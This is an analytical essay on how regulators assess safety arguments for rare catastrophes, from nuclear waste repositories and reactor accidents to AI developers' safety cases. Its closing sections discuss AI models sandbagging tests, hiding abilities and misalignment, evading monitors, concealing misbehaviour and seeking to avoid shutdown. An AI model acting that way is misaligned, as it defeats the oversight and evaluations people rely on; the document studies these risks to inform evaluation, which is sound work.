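An applicant's calculation may contain mistakes that the applicant has no reason to look for. EPA's own sensitivity study let it check whether the result depended on choices DOE had made. Outside experts can question assumptions that the regulator and applicant share. When Posiva applied for the decision in principle in 1999, STUK published its own appraisal together with a consensus report from an external review group.

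EPA can also reject evidence without rejecting the whole repository. Scientists at Los Alamos have been studying how plutonium reacts with iron, because plutonium's chemical form affects how much of it dissolves in brine. EPA's *WIPP News* reports that EPA rejected experiments with magnetite, an iron oxide, because they did not match the accepted model of conditions at WIPP. EPA also rejected earlier experiments with iron metal because they were poorly documented. DOE may be able to use later iron metal experiments if the scientists answer EPA's questions about radiation levels and the ratio of plutonium to iron.

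Such quality checks stop an applicant from using convenient but poorly supported data. But rejecting data because they do not fit the accepted model is risky if the model is wrong. EPA should therefore also ask whether magnetite could form at WIPP.

People objected to the procedure for the new panels as well as the science. EPA received 34 written comments, and many commenters wanted a formal rulemaking, in which the public could comment on a proposed decision. In 2021, EPA staff had written that new panels in undeveloped areas "would likely require a rulemaking". EPA now decided against one, partly because DOE had since shown that the 1987 survey covered the area. It also noted that it had taken comments for more than nine months. The objectors did not change the decision, but they made EPA explain in writing why it had changed its position.

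They also worried that EPA was approving the first part of a much larger expansion. EPA replied that DOE would have to apply separately for panels 13 to 19, and postponed its answers to comments about them. Dividing a large change into several small ones could let DOE avoid a rulemaking, which is necessary only if a change departs significantly from the most recent compliance application. If seven successive changes each raised the calculated release by 10%, the total would nearly double. EPA's limits provide some protection, because they apply to the release from the whole repository, however many steps DOE takes to enlarge it.

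### How independent a reviewer can be

STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the Finnish project since 2000, equivalent to about ten people working full time throughout (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026). A newcomer would need years to understand the site equally well, and might not have noticed how a change of clay could affect the safety case.

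However, STUK has approved the project's earlier steps. If it found a fundamental flaw now, it might have to admit having missed it in 2015, and Finland would have a finished repository it could not use. Long contact can also lead the regulator and the applicant to see the same questions as settled. Posiva developed the design with SKB over several decades, so many of the specialists who know it best have worked on one of the two programmes.

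An approval is good evidence of safety only if the regulator would probably have refused an unsafe repository. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposed repositories are safe and the regulator approves all 90. If it also approves five of the ten unsafe ones, about 5% of approved repositories are unsafe. If it approves only one of the ten, the share falls to about 1%. If it approves all ten, the share is 10%, however long its reviews take.

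EPA's record of granting all four recertifications does not show which kind of regulator EPA is, since a safe repository and a lenient reviewer would both produce that record. The regulators' conduct during the reviews is more informative. STUK let its deadline slip by more than two and a half years and publicly criticized Posiva, while EPA rejected data and demanded a new assessment. Both were willing to make the applicant do more work, but neither case shows that the regulator would have rejected a finished repository.

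A new nuclear energy law that takes effect in early 2027 will give Finland's STUK more responsibility. Government licences would no longer cover technical safety questions in detail, and STUK and the ministry would handle those questions separately (Eduskunta, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp*, 2026). This leaves technical questions to people who understand them, but it also makes an outside opinion, such as the one Sweden got from its environmental court, more valuable.

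### Taking the waste back

Retrievability, the ability to take waste back out of a repository, makes disposal less final. At Olkiluoto, retrieval is easiest while the tunnels are open. After that, workers would have to dig through clay, concrete and rock and handle canisters that are still radioactive. At WIPP, the salt slowly closes around the waste, so retrieval becomes harder even if nobody seals the rooms.

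Posiva could make retrieval easier by leaving the tunnels open longer, but then the repository would depend on people to guard it and pump out water. STUK accepted the Finnish design partly because it should stay safe after closure without monitoring or maintenance. Easy access would also help anyone who wanted to steal the fuel. It therefore makes sense to plan for retrieval during operation but not to delay closure indefinitely.

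Retrieval is also useful only if somebody finds a reason to do it. Operation will reveal some problems, such as unexpected water in the tunnels, clay that is hard to install or faults in the canisters' welds. Even these take time to measure. Suppose the safety case assumes that at most one canister in 1,000 has a faulty weld. If inspectors find no faults in the first 600, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below one in 200.

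A century of operation would provide far less evidence about failures in 50,000 years. In 100 years, a canister would lose about 0.07 mm of copper at the fastest rate calculated for eroded clay and about 0.0005 mm in intact clay. Careful measurements of a retrieved canister could distinguish the two rates. But if the clay erodes only after a future ice age, every canister retrieved in the first century will have corroded at the slow rate.

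The most useful warning may therefore come from a laboratory. If researchers showed in 2060 that copper cracks when it deforms very slowly, Posiva could stop burying canisters and consider retrieving those already buried, even if all of them were still undamaged. So updates to the safety case need to cover new research from elsewhere as well as Posiva's own operating record.

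## Allowing for the chance that the argument itself is wrong

Recertification and updated safety cases can correct an error once somebody finds it. Until then, a regulator has to rely on an argument that may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed that when the stated probability of failure is very small, the chance of an error in the argument can matter more than the stated probability.

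An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has calculated the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The second term covers argument failure, the case in which the model or reasoning behind a stated probability is wrong. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The first term is still about one in a billion, but the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the stated figure. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change that total.

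An error could also mean the true risk is lower than stated. But a figure of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by far more, so allowing for errors almost always raises the estimate. The same correction would make no practical difference to a stated risk of 10%.

Physicists faced this problem when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the danger, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may be right if the physics is right, but treating it as the overall probability would require more confidence in the physics than any human argument has justified.

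### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and his colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments contain serious mistakes. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. By one statistical estimate, the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. These figures are only a rough guide, because biomedical papers differ from a safety case that a regulator has examined for years.

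The mistake can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His error was in the underlying theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

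A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. An influential safety analysis of an earlier American collider used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk that it would destroy the planet below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

That argument did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original figure. An unsound argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so we need separate evidence to estimate the probability of harm when an argument fails.

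A second, independent argument reduces the danger. Mangano argued in a co-written analysis that a black hole would evaporate almost at once, that any that didn't would lose its electric charge only if physicists were wrong about a further point, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But the flaws may not be independent, because physicists with the same training may make the same mistake.

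### The burst drum at WIPP

In September 2013, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory approved a change in how they packed waste for WIPP, the repository for weapons waste in New Mexico. The waste included nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium. Workers had been soaking up the liquid in the waste with an inorganic clay, but switched to an organic absorbent, a cat litter made from wheat.

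Nitrate salts help other materials burn, and wheat is a fuel. *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository* (Tracy, Dustin and Ewing, 2016) reports that someone at the laboratory had pointed out the incompatibility, but that investigators found "no evidence that any type of technical evaluation occurred" before the choice. The laboratory also used an organic chemical to neutralize acid in the waste.

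One of these drums, number 68660, had been in the repository for about 12 days when its contents overheated and forced open the lid at around 11:14 pm on 14 February 2014. Nobody was underground. An air monitor raised the alarm and the ventilation switched to filters, but leaking dampers let some of the air bypass them. The Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations of the February 14, 2014, Radiological Release* (2015) records that 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination.

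About 100 millicuries of plutonium and americium reached the surface, and some of it travelled 900 metres from the exhaust shaft. The highest dose to a worker was about that of a chest X-ray. Managers did not order the 150 or so workers on the surface to a safe location until 9:34 the next morning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cause of New Mexico nuclear waste accident remains a mystery* (2014). DOE had never required the ventilation system to meet nuclear safety standards.

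Los Alamos later packed four full-size drums with similar but non-radioactive material. Only the one that was both sealed and heated to 60°C burst in the way investigators were looking for, after three days. In a vented drum at the same temperature, the reaction died down once the pressure escaped. The WIPP Site Incident Independent Review's *Final Report* (2017) accepted the laboratory's conclusion that a chemical reaction between the salts and the organic material caused the accident, with pressure building up perhaps because a plastic bag had blocked the vent. But the other two drums did not burst at 25°C, which was closer to conditions in the repository. The laboratory's only explanation was that drums vary, for example in how much water they contain.

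The cost was far out of proportion to the radiation dose. *WIPP waste fiasco could cost US$2 billion*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, counts $640 million for the clean-up and up to $1.4 billion for running the repository seven years longer than planned. The second figure is a projection, and the total excludes a complete replacement of the ventilation system.

### Where the 200,000 years came from

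Robert Alvarez, a former Energy Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that WIPP was supposed to have one radioactive release every 200,000 years, "not one in 15 years". Green traces the forecast to a safety analysis made before the repository opened (*New Mexico nuclear waste accident a 'horrific comedy of errors'*).

The figure most likely comes from DOE's safety analysis report for the repository's operations. Rucker (2000), in *Probabilistic Safety Assessment of Operational Accidents at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, reproduces the report's list of accidents, which includes the spontaneous ignition of a drum underground. The probability listed for that accident appears to be 4.8 in a million a year, or once in about 208,000 years. Alvarez did not name his source, so this is an inference from the number and the type of accident, which both match.

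If so, the forecast was narrower than Alvarez described, because it covered one kind of accident rather than every release. The same list put the probability of a crane failure in the building where workers unload the waste at about 1 in 10,000 a year.

DOE's analysts calculated the frequencies with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. A fault tree can leave out the failure that ends up causing an accident, even if its arithmetic is correct. It also describes particular drums and procedures, so it needs revision when a laboratory changes what goes into the drums.

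The analysts estimated the consequences cautiously, assuming that a burning drum held the maximum permitted radioactivity and that no filter worked. They calculated a dose of 330 mSv to a worker on the surface 100 metres away. The real dose was more than a thousand times smaller. Rucker, of an independent group that reviewed WIPP for New Mexico, improved this part of the analysis by running 10,000 simulations with varying weather and drum contents. But even a perfect estimate of the dose would not have corrected the frequency. The group had published separate reports on the uncertainty in the frequencies for the crane and the waste hoist, but neither was the equipment that failed.

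A single accident can be strong evidence against the forecast. At 4.8 in a million a year, the chance of such an accident in 15 years is about 1 in 14,000. Suppose an observer had been 99.9% sure of the forecast and thought that, if it was wrong, the true rate was once in 100 years. At that rate, the chance of an accident in 15 years is 14%. By Bayes' rule, the observer should conclude after the accident that the chance the forecast was wrong is about two in three. The discovery that Los Alamos had changed the absorbent without a proper evaluation makes it much more likely still that the forecast was wrong.

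A single accident in 15 years is compatible with any rate from about once in 3 years to once in 600, so Green relies too heavily on one event in concluding that WIPP is on track for more than 13,000 such accidents in 200,000 years. DOE has also stopped mixing these materials, and new drums have a pressure-release valve. But even once in 600 years is about 350 times the forecast rate.

### A different question from the next 10,000 years

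The failed forecast concerned workers handling drums in an open repository. DOE itself regulates that work, while EPA certifies the repository's performance for the 10,000 years after closure (Department of Energy, 2015). The accident therefore did not refute the 10,000-year assessment. After closure, the salt is expected to creep around the drums and crush them anyway, so a burst lid makes little difference to the assessment.

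Tracy and colleagues agreed that the accident need not compromise long-term safety if DOE learned from it, but they were worried that nobody had anticipated it. The long-term calculation also relies on assumptions about chemistry. Rotting plastic and other organic waste can produce carbon dioxide, which helps plutonium dissolve in brine. DOE put more than 31,000 tonnes of magnesium oxide in the repository to absorb the gas, and its calculation assumed that no gas would remain. Unreliable records of the drums' contents could introduce an error into both the operational and long-term analyses.

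They also questioned the assumed drilling rate. The 100-year average implied 67.3 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, but the rate for 2002 to 2012 implied 148. The convention may therefore understate the danger, though a single decade of an oil boom is an equally weak basis for a 10,000-year forecast.

### Counting damaged reactors

Nuclear reactors provide a longer record than one repository. Their operators calculate the chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. A common goal is to keep that chance below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for existing plants and below 1 in 100,000 for new ones.

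The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when American power reactors had run for a total of about 500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a melt by then was about 2.5%. This suggests that the estimate was too low, but one early accident could also be bad luck.

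The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The observed rate depends on which events count.

| Events counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (United States), Lucens (Switzerland) and Saint-Laurent (France, twice) | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

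If the true average were 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 1 in 3, so the record is compatible with that goal. If the true average were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 1 in 900, so the fleet as a whole has clearly not been that safe.

The industry's defenders object that Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, that Lucens was experimental, and that operators improved their plants after each accident. Critics reply that every accident has something unusual about it, so anyone who excludes each failed reactor afterwards will always find the remaining ones safe. A fair comparison would choose the type of reactor for reasons other than its accident record, then exclude both the accidents and the operating years of the other types.

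At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors, so they do not count as three independent failures. They can be counted as one accident, but assessing each reactor separately can miss what happens when all of them require an emergency response at once.

### Acting on partial confidence

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX to show how wrong an official safety assessment can occasionally be. They ask what a regulator should believe about a new system whose safety argument is probably, but not certainly, right.

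Suppose the regulator has confidence *p* that the failure probability per use is no higher than *q*, and is sure that it is no higher than *Q* even if the argument is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

*pq* + (1 − *p*)*Q*.

If a regulator has 99% confidence in a claimed failure probability of 1 in a billion, and the probability is at most 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the overall bound is about 1 in 100,000. This has the same form as Ord's equation, but each term is an upper limit, so the regulator doesn't have to guess exactly how dangerous the system would be if the claim were wrong.

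The bound improves as the system operates without accidents, and conservative Bayesian inference is used to calculate by how much. After each run of safe use, it takes the worst case that remains among all failure probabilities that fit the regulator's original confidence.

Suppose a regulator is 80% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and knows nothing about how often it fails otherwise. Before the first use, the upper bound on the chance that the next use fails is about 1 in 5. A system that fails half the time would almost certainly fail within a few uses, so a short run of safe uses all but rules it out. After 1,000 safe uses, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 1,000 uses, because it still had a good chance of surviving the trial. The regulator thought such a system unlikely to begin with, so the bound is lower than that, at about 1 in 10,000.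 After 10,000 safe uses, it is about 1 in 54,000.

By Littlewood and Strigini's earlier formula, an observer with no prior opinion would put the chance of failure on the next use, after 1,000 safe ones, at about 1 in 1,000. With the safety argument, the estimate is about a tenth of that, even though the regulator has only 80% confidence in the argument. The risk per use is highest when the system is new, which supports putting a few units into service first and watching them closely.

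In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to a working group of computer dependability specialists, Strigini (2025) stressed that even the best analysts, acting honestly, cannot be 100% sure of such a claim. He recommended "backup claims", more modest claims that hold even if the main one fails. For instance, if an argument for 1 in 10 million is wrong, separate facts might still support 1 in 10,000.

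Adding a backup claim can lower the bound on the failure probability more than making the main claim stricter. In the example with 99% confidence in one in a billion, the bound falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5 million if the developer can also show, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 even if the main argument is wrong. If the developer instead tightened the main claim to one in a trillion, the bound would barely change. Strigini pointed out that regulators already like to see such extra material, which would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

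Operating experience is weaker evidence if the system changes. For most of WIPP's 15 safe years, the drums contained no wheat litter, so those years were little evidence about drums that did. Tracy and colleagues also blame the long clean record for making the staff complacent. Inferring a failure rate from safe operation assumes that safe operation doesn't change the rate, which is doubtful when safety depends on people staying careful. Researchers are still developing the method, for example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

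A repository cannot build up 10,000 years of experience before approval, so it needs backup claims even more than an airliner does. For example, Sweden calculated that people would receive about 1 mSv a year if every canister failed. This calculation puts a limit on the harm to expect if the claims about copper are wrong, as long as the clay still works.

### Whether doubt could block everything

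The obvious objection is that the error terms are guesses. Anyone can say that an argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of error seems to justify stopping the project.

Ord and his colleagues came close to this with the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below about 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought assuming so low a figure would require a substantial argument. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on this chance of disaster, which they admitted nobody really knows. If it were one in a million, the expected toll would be less than one death, and if it were 1 in 100, it would be 6,500.

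They answered the wider worry with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping it than from holding on to it, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils but doesn't settle cases in which critics have proposed a specific way for a disaster to happen, such as a black hole or a corroding canister.

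In those cases, the better reply is to apply the same doubt to the alternatives. For example, the argument that governments will guard surface stores of waste for centuries could also be wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which draws lessons from the Challenger space shuttle disaster, similarly argues that doing nothing is one option among others. Decision-makers often have to work with rough probabilities from experts' judgement because they have nothing better.

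A record of past safety claims can also make some of the guesses less arbitrary. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often such claims were wrong, and by how much. The 250-fold fall in the Yucca Mountain dose estimate and the leak rate at Decatur, roughly 2,000 times the highest forecast, would both belong in the record. But the record must also include the claims that held up, because a list of only famous failures would exaggerate how often arguments fail.

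Ord and his colleagues applied their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the stated figure of one in a billion is right. If the remaining 10% is the chance that the correct figure is one in a million, the average is still about one in 10 million. Their conclusion that nobody should take one in a billion at face value therefore holds even for a reader who strongly doubts their argument.

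The same guesses are much less reliable for deciding whether a project passes a limit. In the first example, changing the chance of a flaw from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 raises the total from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. If the limit is one in a million, the project passes on the first guess and fails on the second. A regulator would do better to ask for evidence that the harm would be limited if the argument failed than to debate which guess is right.

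## What AI developers claim about rare catastrophic failures, and on what evidence

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that their most capable models will not cause a catastrophe. They consider dangers ranging from a model helping someone build a biological weapon to a model sabotaging the company that runs it. No such catastrophe has happened, so they have to argue from tests of milder or simulated behaviour.

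### Three arguments and what tests leave out

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not try to cause one. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for all three kinds of evidence. While the danger is barely plausible, Anthropic expects to rely mainly on evidence that models are incapable of sabotage. As models improve, it expects to rely more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about whether models are inclined to deceive.

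To show that a model can't cause a harm, testers give it tasks that the harm would require, such as hiding a flaw in a piece of code. These tests don't measure the probability that a model that fails them could still cause the harm in real use. The model might do better with tools or instructions that the testers didn't try, or it might have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

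Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the test 95% of the time, and a model that has it and tries to pass fails 5% of the time. If the model fails, the tester's estimate should drop to about 0.6%. But if a capable model has a 30% chance of failing deliberately, the estimate should drop only to about 4%. Repeating the test would not help much, because a model hiding its ability would fail again.

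Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that read a model's work, and limits on what the model can access. Developers test them by having people or other models try to get past them. These tests don't show how likely the safeguards are to miss a real attempt by a person or model with better ideas than the testers. If 300 test attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of similar attacks below about 1%, but it gives no bound for a different kind of attack.

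Repeated attempts help an outside attacker, who needs only one success, but they can help the developer if the danger is a misbehaving model inside the company, because catching it once may be enough. A monitor that catches half of all attempts has about a one in a thousand chance of missing ten in a row, if its misses are independent. But if it cannot detect a certain kind of attack, it will miss all ten attempts of that kind. Anthropic uses a version of this repeated-attempts argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

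To show that a model would not try to cause harm, testers put it in staged situations where it could misbehave, and they look for signs of bad intentions. These tests cannot measure how likely the model is to misbehave in situations they leave out, including any where it can tell that it is not being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

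Multiplying the three probabilities would probably understate the risk, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers is likely to be able to hide its intentions and evade monitors too. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has this skill, and that a model with it has a 1 in 10 chance of attempting serious harm and a 1 in 2 chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall probability is then 1 in 2,000, or 500 times higher. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in arguments that assumed separately written programs fail independently.

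### What developers and lawmakers call acceptable

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not, for example, carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation if other companies don't. Under its earlier policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did.

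Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the world may become less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. It has promised that, if it has a clear lead in building models that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it has a strong argument. The standard therefore depends partly on competitors, whereas the dose limit for Yucca Mountain does not depend on how safe other countries' repositories are.

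The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm once a model reaches a "high" level of dangerous capability. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). DeepMind also uses earlier alert thresholds, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay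 below the corresponding critical level. The gap between the two must therefore be large enough to cover progress that nobody has measured yet.

Companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, leave a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words.

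California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

None of these five texts sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Their numbers describe how much harm counts as catastrophic or how capable a model must be to reach a threshold. A model would reach one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost. AI developers have to decide for themselves what "acceptable" or "sufficient" means, whereas the developer of a Swedish nuclear waste repository must compare its result with a risk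 of one in a million a year.

Leaving out a number is reasonable if nobody could show that a model meets it. A developer told to prove a risk below one in a million might simply choose assumptions that give the required answer. But EPA's argument for a fixed dose limit applies here too, because a bad result is easier to excuse when no limit was set. The problem is worse when the developer judges its own risk assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although the company considers it best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

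Even deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold takes judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic gives its overall conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a February 2026 report, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic had seen previous versions of Mythos Preview misbehave to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, conceal what they were doing.

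By August, the rating for misalignment had moved from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including cyberattacks that three of the models had carried out during internal tests. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic retroactively revised another rating because of this gap.

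Anthropic deserves credit for changing its ratings in response to bad news. But outsiders can check a rating against events only if its words correspond to ranges of probability. In the climate panel's estimates for carbon storage, for example, "very likely" means 90 to 99%. Without such ranges, a rating of "low" is consistent with almost any record short of a catastrophe.

The August report divides the case on misalignment into eight main claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing them. Several later claims depend on it. For instance, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because it has not seen any in earlier models or in its tests. That is good evidence only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment. The first limitation Anthropic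 lists is that it may have underestimated covert capabilities.

Anthropic also claims to have considered enough ways for misalignment to cause a catastrophe. It examines eight pathways, including sabotaged safety research, hidden flaws in code and a model that copies itself to outside computers. These pathways are closer to the seven calculations for Yucca Mountain than to the 374 features, events and processes behind those calculations. But DOE also had to justify each item it left out, and it checked its list against a second one. Anthropic relies more on its own effort to think of every pathway.

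METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, and criticized both the overall argument and the interpretation of test results. METR could reach this conclusion without showing that the true risk was high.

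The review of the August misalignment argument was lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication. The reviewers expect different terms in future. A right of veto weakens published reviews as evidence, because readers cannot know whether the developer would have vetoed or redacted a harsher one.

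Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when the model can automate AI research and the public report omits information that outside researchers would consider important. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a public or private review of all or part of any report. In a full review, the reviewers would see nearly everything and could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information.

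### Forecasting from a small set of queries

Even when a model answers a test question safely, developers can learn how likely it was to give a dangerous answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these small probabilities to predict failures that would appear only among many more queries than were tested.

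They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can ask the same question many times or, for one specific answer, calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Let *S* be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that, among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

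ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest test scores. To forecast the worst of *n* queries in real use, they extend the line to where the share is 1/*n* and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln *p* by the same factor. The table shows an invented example with a factor of two-thirds. A tester has measured the first two rows and forecast the others.

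| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly reveal no failures, but among a million queries, at least one would probably produce the behaviour about once in every 15 tries.

The total risk can be high even if each query carries very little. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the total risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

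### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model without the usual refusals wrote the queries, 100,000 at a time. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with what happened among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

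The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across the main experiments was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

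The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one. Underestimates give a developer false confidence. An average error of 50-fold may be tolerable if the forecast is 10,000 times below the level that would worry a developer, but not if it is only ten times below.

In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each question at least 100 times and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of information. They then forecast whether any question would elicit that information more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

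They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked it multiple-choice questions while varying its standing instructions for jobs such as acting as a health assistant. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

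### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Developers can make this assumption more plausible by sampling test queries from past use or a small trial release. But attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, and people find new uses for a model as it improves. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts remain after such changes.

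The experiments also covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, since this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the line over six factors of ten instead of three, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Butler and Finelli had a similar problem projecting software failures, although Jones and colleagues could at least check their own projection over part of the range.

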